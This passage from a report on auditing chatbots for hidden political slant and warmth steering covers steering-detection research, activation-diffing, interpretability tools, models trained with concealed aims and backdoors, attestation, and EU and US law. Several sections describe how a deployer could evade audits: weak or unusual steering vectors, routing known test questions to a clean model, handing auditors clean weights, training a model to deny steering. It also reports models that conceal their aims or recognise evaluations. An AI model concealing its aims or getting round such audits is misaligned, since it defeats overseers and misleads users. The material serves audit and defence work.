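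Nothing in the results suggests that OpenAI wanted to slant anyone's answers. Memory is a feature that users can see and switch off, and making answers relevant to a person may also move them towards what that person already thinks. But the audit shows that a leading product can give different users politically different answers without the difference appearing in any API test. The same design could find a difference that a company had created on purpose, as long as it depended on memory.

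Comparing a chatbot's answers with memory on and off would miss a slant that stayed the same in both settings. The researchers note that even with memory off, a model can often see the user's full name and approximate location. A company could also choose whose answers to slant based on account records that the memory setting does not affect. To look for such a slant, an auditor would have to compare different people's answers with memory off.

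### How far to trust AI judges

The Princeton judges saw the four answers to a question together, in random order, without knowing which ones had used memory. With this design, a judge who rates every answer one point too far to the right doesn't change the differences between them. That error would matter a lot, though, if the researchers wanted to claim that ChatGPT's answers lean left or right overall.

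Other errors do not cancel out. A judge might detect praise for one party more reliably than praise for the other. The blinding may also have been incomplete, since an answer that mentions the user's job reveals that the chatbot used memory. One of the judges was a model from OpenAI, which also makes ChatGPT, and even models from different companies can make the same mistakes because they are trained on similar text.

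AI judges are still hard to avoid, because few projects can pay people to read thousands of answers. In Kim and colleagues' study, ten people and GPT-4o largely agreed about the slant of short statements written to express an opinion, but a difference in emphasis between two long, polite answers is harder to rate. An auditor could have people from both parties rate a random sample of the answers and check whether they agree with the AI judges on both the direction and the average size of the difference.

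### How many answers a test needs

Suppose a tester sorts answers into those that favour one side and those that do not, and compares two groups, such as answers from before and after an update. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from share p₁ to share p₂, at the usual 5% level, the number needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If slanted answers rise from 50% to 70%, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.21 = 0.46 and the squared difference is 0.04, so n is about 90. If they rise only to 55%, the bracket barely changes, but the squared difference falls to 0.0025 and n rises to about 1,560. Detecting a shift a quarter as large therefore takes about 17 times as many answers.

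A shift from 50% to 55% equals 0.1 standard deviations, about the same as the average movement towards the user's party in the Princeton audit. A small study that compares unrelated groups would usually miss an effect of this size. The Princeton researchers made such an effect easier to detect by comparing answers to the same question from the same person, which removes much of the other variation.

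The tester also has to know which questions to check. Someone who checks 100 separate questions at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms if nothing has changed. A simple correction is to make the significance level 100 times stricter for each question, but detecting the shift to 55% then takes about 3,700 answers per group instead of 1,560. A tester can avoid the correction by choosing one question or one combined score in advance, but may choose the wrong one.

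### What a tester is likely to miss

A slant that applies only to certain users is much harder to find. Suppose a company raises the share of slanted answers from 50% to 70%, but only for one user in ten. Across all users, the share rises to 52%. A tester with randomly chosen accounts would need about 9,800 answers in each group to detect the change, compared with 90 if they knew which users to test. If the company picks its targets by age, location or signs of loneliness, a tester's newly created accounts may never receive the extra slanted answers.

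Tests can also miss a slant confined to a narrow topic. A chatbot could be balanced on standard questionnaire topics such as abortion, guns and taxes but slanted on one local referendum. A test in September would miss a change that a company makes in the last week of October and reverses after the vote. A company might also recognise the test. Fang and colleagues warn that a dishonest reseller could spot familiar test questions and send only those to the genuine model. A deployer could similarly spot a well-known political questionnaire and send its questions to an unslanted model.

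A gradual increase in warmth is hard to detect because each step is small. Suppose a company raises the steering strength by 0.05 a week for ten weeks. In Kirk and colleagues' tests, one unit raised the score for relationship-seeking by 2.39 points out of 10, so each weekly step would add about 0.12 points and the whole change about 1.2. A tester would probably see no difference between one week and the next, but might see one between the first week and the last. The tester would need an account with ten weeks of conversation and saved answers from the beginning.

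Even then, a warmth score describes only the chatbot's replies. To measure dependence, an auditor would have to follow real people over time, as Kirk and colleagues did.

### Donated conversations and repeated tests

Simulated users can cover some of these gaps. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes an audit in which AI-driven users with different politics held multi-turn conversations with ChatGPT and Grok. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) sets out a stricter design for chatbots that search the web. The design changes only the system's stored information about the user, such as a party or a favourite publisher, and keeps the question and the available search results the same. Any consistent difference must then come from that stored information. Simulated users are easy to create in large numbers, but their histories are invented and may lack whatever would trigger a slant in a real account.

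Real users can also donate their data. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) studies ChatGPT's memory this way, using European data protection law, which lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them. Donated conversations include the topics people really ask about and can span months, so they are one of the few sources that could show a chatbot growing warmer towards a particular person.

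Donated chat histories are weaker evidence of what caused a difference. People ask different questions in different words, so two donors' answers may differ for that reason alone. Volunteers may not resemble other users, and their conversations can be very private. The Princeton audit addressed some of these problems by sending the same questions through every account and letting participants read the answers and hide anything before sharing them. A larger panel could combine the two methods, using donated histories to find users and topics that look unusual, and fixed questions to test them.

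Repeated testing can reveal changes over time. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes a project that questioned 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, using more than 12,000 prompts and collecting over 16 million responses, or about 110 answers per prompt from each model. If a model changed halfway through, a tester would have about 55 answers to each prompt from before the change and 55 from after. That is enough to detect a rise from 50% to 75% in how often it gave a particular answer, but not a rise to 55%. Detecting smaller shifts would require pooling many related questions.

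Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that during the 2026 election, researchers at MIT were still developing ways to analyse their data and thought it too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias.

A series of saved answers can show that a chatbot has changed, but not why. An election answer may shift because a candidate said something new, the search tool found different pages, the company updated the model for unrelated reasons, or someone deliberately slanted the answer. Questions about settled history can help rule out the news as a cause, but telling the other causes apart would require the company's records or access to the model's weights.

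## Looking for steering with access to the model's internals

In an inside audit, the auditor can examine the model's weights or activations and look directly for the cause of a slant. The easiest method would be to ask the chatbot, if models could detect when someone had altered their activations.

### Asking the model

In 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised a test of whether a model can report on its own internal states. As described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), he added the activations for a known concept to a model's own as it ran, then compared the model's report with the concept he had added. Researchers call the first step concept injection, and it is the same operation as steering. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes it as injecting "thoughts" into a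 model. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best and could sometimes name the concept, but Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tried to train seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, to detect steering reliably. To build a vector for a concept such as London, they took the activations for "Tell me about London" and subtracted the average for 152 neutral words, mostly household objects. They added the vector about two-thirds of the way through the layers, at the last token of the prompt, and fine-tuned each model to report whether a concept had been injected and, if so, which one. They then tested the models on 121 concepts absent from the training data. The table gives results for five of the seven models.

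| Model | Injections detected before training | After training | Concept named correctly after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models reported an injection in the 125 trials without one, but the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 2%. Even a 1% rate would be a problem if steering were rare. If a company steered 100 out of 100,000 conversations, the best model at that rate would catch about 96 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be real.

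Detection also depended on the strength of the injection. Gemma detected nothing at a strength of 0.5, 56% of injections at 1 and 94% at 2. Fonseca Rivera and Africa had predicted a sharp rise like this from a simple statistical model, in which the ease of detection is

D = αu

Here α is the steering strength and u measures how far the vector stands out from the ordinary variation in activations between prompts. An ideal detector with a 5% false alarm rate catches a share Φ(D − 1.645) of injections, where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If u is 2, an invented value, the detector catches 26% of injections at a strength of 0.5, 64% at 1 and 99% at 2. A deployer who wants to avoid detection therefore has a second reason to steer weakly, besides keeping the prose readable. The vectors in this study and in Kirk and colleagues' trial have different lengths, so their steering strengths are not comparable,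 and it is unclear on which side of the threshold a warm chatbot would fall.

Detection also depends on how an engineer builds the vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa made vectors in several other ways and gave them all the same length. Gemma detected vectors 64% to 96% of the time when they pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, but only 1% to 9% of the time when they pointed elsewhere, as vectors from three common statistical methods did. A deployer might therefore escape detection by using a method unfamiliar to the model, provided the new vector still produced the slant. It plausibly would if Venkatesh and Kurapath are right that many different vectors can produce the same behaviour.

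Training models to detect steering did not help them resist it. When steered towards wrong answers to factual questions, all five models tested gave the wrong answer more often after the training than before. For Gemma, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This was partly because untrained models tended to produce garbled text under strong steering, while trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also lowered Gemma's score on school maths problems from 82.8% to 13.0%, and Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1%. Weakening the added weights by a tenth raised Gemma's maths score only to 33.2%.

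Few companies would accept such drawbacks in a product. A company covertly steering its chatbot would have even less reason to train it to tell users, and could train or instruct it to deny the steering. The method would be more useful to an auditor who trained a separate copy of the model and applied the company's steering vectors to it, but an auditor who already had the vectors would hardly need a model to report them.

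### Whether the reports mean anything

Some models' activations contain more information about an injection than their answers do. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion weights denied that anyone had injected a concept into the earlier part of its conversation. When the researchers converted the activations at intermediate layers into word predictions, they found clear signs of detection, which faded in the last few layers. Giving the model accurate information about introspection in AI raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

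The model also became better at identifying which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would take about 3.17 bits (log₂ 9). Changing the prompt can strengthen this partial signal, so a deployer who writes the system prompt could presumably also suppress it.

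Other researchers doubt that such reports are about the model's internal state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from manipulation of their input. They suggest that the models detect something unusual without detecting that someone has intervened. *Introspection or entropy?* tests a simpler explanation, that injecting a concept makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including unrelated factual ones. It concludes that current open models do not meet the conditions for real introspection.

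For an auditor, whether a model truly introspects matters less than whether its reports distinguish steering from other causes. On present evidence, an odd prompt can trigger false reports of steering in untrained models, while trained models miss unfamiliar vectors. In his review *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated the main experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. For instance, some models deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves as AIs. He adds that the most plausible candidates for real introspection are models that only their makers can examine directly.

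Fonseca Rivera and Africa's main tests used separate concepts such as London, false answers to factual questions, and willingness to obey harmful requests. They did not include a partisan slant or a warmer manner. Steering toward either might be harder to detect because political and friendly language is already part of ordinary conversation, so the vector may stand out less.

### Recovering the vector from a running system

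An auditor who can record the activations of the live chatbot doesn't need its cooperation. The auditor runs the same text, including the hidden system prompt, through an unaltered copy of the model and subtracts one set of activations from the other. At the first layer where the company steers, the result is

(h + αv) − h = αv

which is the steering vector multiplied by its strength. At earlier layers the two sets should match, apart from small rounding errors. An undisclosed system prompt would leave a different pattern, because extra text changes the activations from the first layers onwards.

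The subtraction works even when the steering is weak, as long as it exceeds the rounding errors, and no matter how the company made the vector. But a company can limit steering to certain subjects, as Anthropic did in June, so the auditor has to record conversations on those subjects. The subtraction also doesn't show what the vector does. To find out, the auditor could add the vector to a clean copy of the model at a higher strength and read the answers, or use a tool that describes activations in words.

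### Translating activations into text

Anthropic published such a tool in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). It consists of two copies of a language model trained together. The first copy receives the activations at one token and writes a short description of them. The second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry as much of the information in the activations as possible.

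The researchers measure the quality of the reconstruction as

F = 1 − E / E₀

where E is the average squared error of the reconstruction and E₀ is the error from always guessing the average activations. A score of 0 is no better than that guess, and 1 is perfect. The pair began at 0.3 to 0.4, after practice on summaries written by Claude, and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward does not require the descriptions to be true, and many contain false statements. For example, when given a text about Korean historical records, the tool mentioned a specific source that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens. They could check this only for claims about the text the model was reading. Auditors most need the claims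 about what the model believes or intends, but no one can check those directly.

One experiment is fairly close to a search for hidden steering. The researchers steered Claude Opus 4.6 towards or away from the belief that it was being tested, then counted how many of its answers had descriptions that mentioned this belief. On all six sets of test questions, the count rose when they steered towards the belief and fell when they steered away from it. This happened even on general knowledge questions, where the model's written answers never mentioned being tested. An auditor might detect a partisan vector in a similar way, but these researchers knew which belief to look for.

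An auditor would also have to allow for the subject of the conversation. The tool flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions as showing awareness of a test, and in both sessions the user was designing tests. Descriptions of a conversation about an election will naturally mention parties and candidates, so the auditor would need to compare these descriptions with those from an unsteered copy given the same text.

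The tool has helped find one behaviour that depended on the model's inference about the user. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred early on, from very thin evidence, that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. A company that slanted answers for certain kinds of user might leave similar traces, since the model would have to represent the kind of user before slanting its answer.

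### Finding a planted aim

To test whether the tool helps in a full audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a secret aim. Its training data included an invented academic paper listing 52 supposed preferences of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. These included a preference for chocolate in recipes and a preference against advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 and to conceal why.

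An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then questioned the model with different sets of tools. To succeed, it had to discover that the model knew about these preferences and was exploiting them. With the new tool and the ability to talk to the model, the agent could do this without seeing any training data, which had not been reliably possible with earlier tools. In a typical successful run, it asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found descriptions that connected the chocolate to known biases in reward models.

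The tool mainly helped the agent work out what the odd behaviours had in common, and did not significantly increase the number it found. This would suit a political audit, in which a tester notices a few one-sided answers and wants to know whether they share a cause. The results also depended on which layer the tool read. Descriptions from just before the middle layer mentioned reward models, but those from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned only individual preferences. When the agent could search only the early training data, which contained the invented paper, a plain text search did well and the new tool added nothing.

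The planted aim was a form of sycophancy towards the scoring system, not users, so the result is weak evidence about whether the tool would expose a chatbot built to flatter people, seek their friendship or favour a political party. The closest test of that kind is AuditBench, a set of 56 models released in 2026 with 14 hidden behaviours between them. Some of the models defer to users too readily, some oppose AI regulation and some are secretly loyal to a particular country, and they do not admit it when asked. An auditing agent did best with tools that only questioned the model in varied ways. Tools that read the model's internals sometimes helped, but less. All 56 models got their behaviour from training, so the benchmark does not test steering vectors.

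Audits of a model's internals may become more important as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, which makes methods for inspecting activations more urgent. The team is concerned about models that misbehave against their makers' wishes. The same methods could expose a slant that the maker wanted, but the company would then be auditing itself.

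### Comparing a model with its earlier version

If a company has put the slant into the weights, an auditor can compare the model with the version it started from. Anthropic compares this to programmers checking an update by reading the 50 lines that changed instead of the whole program. The auditor then has to work out what the changed weights do.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found a simple method for detecting fine-tuning on a single subject. They ran random text through a model before and after fine-tuning, took the difference in activations at the first few tokens, and used it as a steering vector. The steered model then wrote text resembling the fine-tuning data, even though the random text was unrelated to it. A model trained only on one party's speeches might be easy to expose this way. But they also found that mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of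 the effect, and a company that wanted a capable chatbot would probably do that anyway.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the two versions neuron by neuron. A neuron here is a small unit inside a layer that responds to certain inputs. When it responds, it adds its own fixed vector to the model's running total:

h′ = h + a(x)w

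Here w is the neuron's vector, and a(x) is how strongly the neuron responds to the input x. This is the steering formula, except that the strength now depends on the input. A single neuron could therefore slant the model's answers on one subject without affecting its answers on others.

Shone and Dunlap looked for the neurons responsible for three kinds of planted behaviour in open models. These were backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when it sees a certain trigger; emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general; and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that appears unrelated to it. They report that their approach helps an auditor find hidden behaviours, and they built auditing methods that need only the model's weights. They also found that fine-tuning tends to reuse neurons'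 existing functions, so an auditor can often start from what a neuron did before fine-tuning.

A backdoor is the closest of the three to a covert political slant, since its trigger could be a candidate's name or a sign that the user is lonely. But a backdoor's effect is usually obvious once someone finds the trigger, while a slant might change only which true facts the model mentions. The study was not designed to test that kind of slant or a gradual increase in warmth.

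Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had supposedly lost dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Tam found something similar about political neutrality. Both results suggest checking a model's internals before accepting that further training has removed a slant.

Like the outside tests, this kind of comparison fails if the reference version already has the slant. It also misses steering that a company applies while the model runs, because the two weight files are then identical.

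### Showing that the audited model is the one people use

Any audit of a model's internals depends on the company handing over the system it actually runs. A company could give the auditor clean weights and a harmless system prompt, then add a steering vector in the public service. With software like vLLM Hook, it could apply the vector to only some requests. Even a thorough audit would then miss the steering, because the auditor would have inspected a different system from the one most users talk to.

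To rule out steering, an auditor needs evidence about more than the model's weights. The system prompt can slant an answer, and so can steering vectors, depending on the layers and strengths at which they are applied. A classifier that decides when to steer can also slant answers, as can a program that selects among draft replies.

One possible answer is a signed record of the configuration. The company passes each file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different string. The company signs the fingerprints with a private key, so it cannot later deny having issued them. To prevent it from quietly rewriting the history, each record includes the fingerprint of the one before:

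rₜ = H(rₜ₋₁, cₜ)

where H is the hash function, cₜ is the configuration at time t, and rₜ is the new fingerprint. If the company later alters the entry for the week before an election, every fingerprint after it stops matching. The company can publish the fingerprints without revealing the prompts or vectors and show the files themselves only to an auditor, if the auditor has a right to see them.

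A signature proves who issued a record but not that the record is true. An auditor could test the records with donated conversations, since the company cannot know in advance which users will donate. The auditor would load the recorded configuration and check whether it was likely to have produced the words the user received. If the company had falsified one record in a hundred and every check were perfect, about 300 randomly chosen conversations would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Real checks would be much weaker because a mild steering vector changes the probability of each word only slightly. A single reply would rarely be enough to detect the steering, so the auditor would have to pool many.

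Hardware attestation tries to establish what a machine is running without trusting the company. The chip's maker installs a secret key in each processor. When the processor loads a program into a protected area of memory, it computes the program's fingerprint. A user's device can send the processor a random number, which the processor signs together with the fingerprint. The signature shows that a genuine chip produced the report, and the random number shows that the report is new. If the fingerprint matches the one in the audit, the device sends the user's message.

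This protects only against changes that the fingerprint covers. If an audited program accepts steering vectors from an outside file or as part of each request, its fingerprint would stay the same whatever vector it received. The auditor would have to confirm that the program rejects any vector outside the measured configuration. The device also has to check the fingerprint, and it usually does so through an app written by the company that runs the chatbot.

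Software companies have signed their releases for decades, and signing a model file or a prompt requires no new technology. It is harder to keep a truthful record of settings that may differ between millions of users and change every day. Attestation is newer but already in commercial use. Nvidia has built it into its data-centre processors since the H100, and Apple's Private Cloud Compute has used it since 2024 for some AI requests from Apple devices. The device sends a request only to servers that prove they are running software listed in a public log.

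Apple designed that system to protect users' data, not to show that nobody has slanted the answers, and adapting it to a chatbot whose prompts and vectors change often would take considerable work. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that lets someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors, in some cases including the keys that sign the reports. This weakness matters more here than in most uses. Customers who rent computing power can hope that the data centre's owner keeps such attackers out, but an auditor checking a chatbot company may have to consider that the company itself has physical access to the servers.

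## What European and American law already requires

An auditor can inspect a chatbot's prompts, vectors and records only with the company's consent or a legal right to see them. As of early December 2026, the main European and American rules on chatbots create few such rights. Lawmakers did not write these rules with steering in mind, and most of them rely on older ideas about manipulation, deception and advertising. Whether they apply to a steered chatbot depends largely on how the steering affects users and what the company has told them.

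### The EU's ban on manipulation

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, took effect in 2024 and applies in stages. Article 5, which lists banned practices, has applied since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) bans companies from supplying or using an AI system if all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
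- The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to.
- They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
- The result causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain these conditions. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but national regulators will probably use them as a starting point.

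The Commission describes a subliminal technique as one that influences people without their being aware of the influence, how it works, or its effect on their decisions and opinions. Most of its examples are sounds or images too faint or brief to perceive. A steering vector is also hidden from users, but they read every word of the reply it shapes. The closest example to steering is misdirection, in which a system draws attention to some content so that people overlook the rest. A chatbot that keeps choosing facts that favour one party does something similar. A regulator would still struggle to build a case on that example alone, because the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

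Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine people's free choice, typically by exploiting biases or personal weaknesses. The ban covers even influence that people notice but cannot resist, so it could apply to a chatbot that openly pleads with users not to log off. The manipulation also need not be intended, since a model can learn it from its training data or from users' ratings. A company has a defence if the behaviour was incidental and it had taken suitable precautions.

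Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information. The Commission may excuse ordinary invented facts if the company warned users and built in safeguards, but it is less likely to do so for systems used in sensitive areas, including elections.

The distortion of behaviour must be substantial. To judge this, the Commission suggests looking to EU consumer law, where the test is whether a practice is likely to affect the average consumer's decision. A regulator might therefore not have to prove that a chatbot changed any particular person's behaviour, and controlled trials such as Aldahoul and colleagues' could be useful evidence. Under consumer law, even accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a way that distorts people's decisions, so a slanted answer may still be unlawful if every fact in it is true.

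According to the guidelines, people need to understand their options, the risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect their behaviour to make an informed decision. Users who do not know that a company has made its chatbot warmer lack some of that understanding. But the guidelines do not create a separate duty to tell users, and they exclude lawful persuasion from the ban.

Significant harm is probably the hardest condition to meet. The Act's preamble mentions serious effects on physical or psychological health and on financial interests. Bad investment advice could cause such harm. A changed opinion on tax, or a vote for a different candidate, does not clearly qualify, though the list is not exhaustive. On warmth, Kirk and colleagues found signs of dependence but no detectable effect on average emotional health after a month. A complaint based on such averages would probably fail,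 but one about a user who came to serious harm might succeed.

Article 5(1)(b) also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, but only where significant harm is likely. Loneliness is not on that list, so a company that made its chatbot warmer with lonely users would not obviously break this rule.

National authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. Anyone can complain to an authority, but they have to notice the problem first.

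According to the guidelines, the Act exempts research done before a product's release but not tests on the public, so a company could not excuse a live experiment with several steering strengths as research. The Commission also considers it deceptive when an AI system learns to recognise an evaluation and suspends its bad behaviour until the evaluation ends. A company would be doing much the same thing deliberately if it sent well-known political questionnaires to an unslanted model to avoid detection.

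The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) describes later deadlines for some duties and new bans concerning non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The amendment did not change the ban on manipulation.

### Labels and the largest models

Article 50 of the Act deals with transparency. As COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms, it has applied since August 2, 2026 despite the delays elsewhere. Its main duties are these:

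- Companies that build chatbots must design them so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.
- They must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read.
- Deployers must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

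Products already on the market in August had until December 2 to add the software-readable marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum fine for breaking Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

None of these duties requires a company to tell users that its chatbot is slanted. A chatbot can announce that it is an AI, mark all its text as AI-generated and still favour one party in every answer. A label also does little to prevent dependence, since participants in Kirk and colleagues' study knew they were talking to an AI and still became more attached to the warm versions.

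Companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models have further duties to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It defines this risk as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It mentions long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

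The code comes closer than any other European text to describing a covert slant, because it covers changes in belief, whereas Article 5(1)(a) applies only to harmful decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories have to evaluate their models, reduce any unacceptable risk and report to the Commission's AI Office. They could evaluate their models with Google DeepMind's method, which measures manipulative tactics separately from their effects.

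But the code targets large-scale risks from powerful models, so a small political slant might not qualify. The full reports go to the regulator, not to users. A deployer that adds its own steering vector or prompt to someone else's model has made no commitments under the code.

### Elections and paid political messages in the EU

The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its intended purpose is to influence an election or how people vote. Its provider must manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight, among other duties. The July amendments postponed these duties by 16 months, to December 2027.

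Even then, they may have little effect on a covert slant, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. A campaign group selling a canvassing chatbot would probably declare its purpose, while a company that secretly slanted a general assistant would not.

If a party pays for the slant, the EU's regulation on political advertising applies. Since October 2025, it has required each political advertisement to have a label naming the sponsor and the election concerned, and a notice giving details such as the amount paid. Companies can use personal data to target these advertisements online only if people have explicitly agreed, and they cannot use profiles based on sensitive data such as political opinions. Sponsors from outside the EU cannot buy political advertising in the three months before a vote.

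A chatbot company that took a political party's money to favour it in answers would have trouble meeting these requirements without revealing the deal. A company that favoured a party without payment, because of its owner's convictions, would be in a stronger position. The regulation also covers some unpaid messages designed to influence a vote, but the company could argue that ordinary answers to users' questions are not advertisements. How the regulation applies to such answers remains unsettled.

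### Deception under section 5 of the FTC Act

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, relies mainly on section 5 of the FTC Act, a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* traces the test for deception to a 1983 FTC statement. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choices. Leaving out an important fact can be enough, and the FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

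The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed on July 1, 2026, would apply the test for deception to slanted AI. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* sets out the argument. Companies market AI systems as tools for solving problems, so consumers expect the systems to aim for accurate answers. A company that deliberately steers the answers towards another objective without saying so is therefore probably deceiving its customers.

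The FTC uses "steer" to mean any deliberate design choice, not just steering vectors. Its main example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the company sees as historical injustices. The company's motive makes no difference. The FTC applies the same reasoning to companies that alter answers because of public pressure or to comply with state laws such as Colorado's AI act. It does not treat hallucinations as deception.

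A company can avoid liability by telling users that its system puts certain objectives ahead of their requests. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the company cannot hide this disclosure in its terms of service or fine print. Anthropic's original, hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 would probably not have met this requirement, since the company disclosed it only in the system card.

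The proposal has met several objections. Sayyed (2026), in comments that the policy group TechFreedom published, agrees that people deserve to know when a system pursues unexpected objectives. But he argues that the FTC infers a promise of accuracy from advertising language that its own 1983 statement would treat as puffery. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) replied that models are not unbiased to begin with and that removing unlawful bias improves them. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026) points out that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and the real one involved a more ordinary false claim about what a product could do.

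Sayyed's objection is weaker where a company has made a specific promise. If a company advertised its chatbot as politically neutral while steering it towards one party, the FTC could bring an ordinary deception case. A court might read a vaguer claim, such as xAI's description of Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", as either a promise or puffery.

The FTC's focus on accuracy also makes slant easier to challenge when it relies on false statements. If a deployer shifted opinions using only true facts, the FTC could still argue that the selection of facts misleads people, but it could not make that case by listing errors.

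The public comment period closed on July 31. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists the proposal as still under consultation, and no final version appears to have followed. A final version would still be guidance, and the FTC would have to prove deception in each case. The penalties are also milder than Europe's. For a first violation of section 5, the FTC can usually order a company to change its conduct but cannot fine it.

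### The FTC's investigations of AI companies

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The investigation began in the summer. According to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), each company received a 50-page demand for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

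The investigation shows that the FTC can obtain internal documents that outside researchers cannot. Marketing materials would be especially useful in a deception case, because the FTC could compare what a company promised with what its safeguards did. Nothing in these reports suggests that the agency is asking about steering vectors or political slant.

An earlier FTC inquiry dealt more directly with dependence. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how the companies make money from users' engagement. It used a power that lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

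### California's companion chatbot law

The governor approved the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (SB 243, 2025) in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, for example by showing human-like features and keeping up a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts some products, such as bots used only for customer service.

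This definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on what the company calls it. Kirk and colleagues' vector strengthened much the same features. A company that steered a general assistant to be warmer could therefore turn it into a companion chatbot in the eyes of the law, and take on these duties:

- It must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and warn that it may not be suitable for minors.
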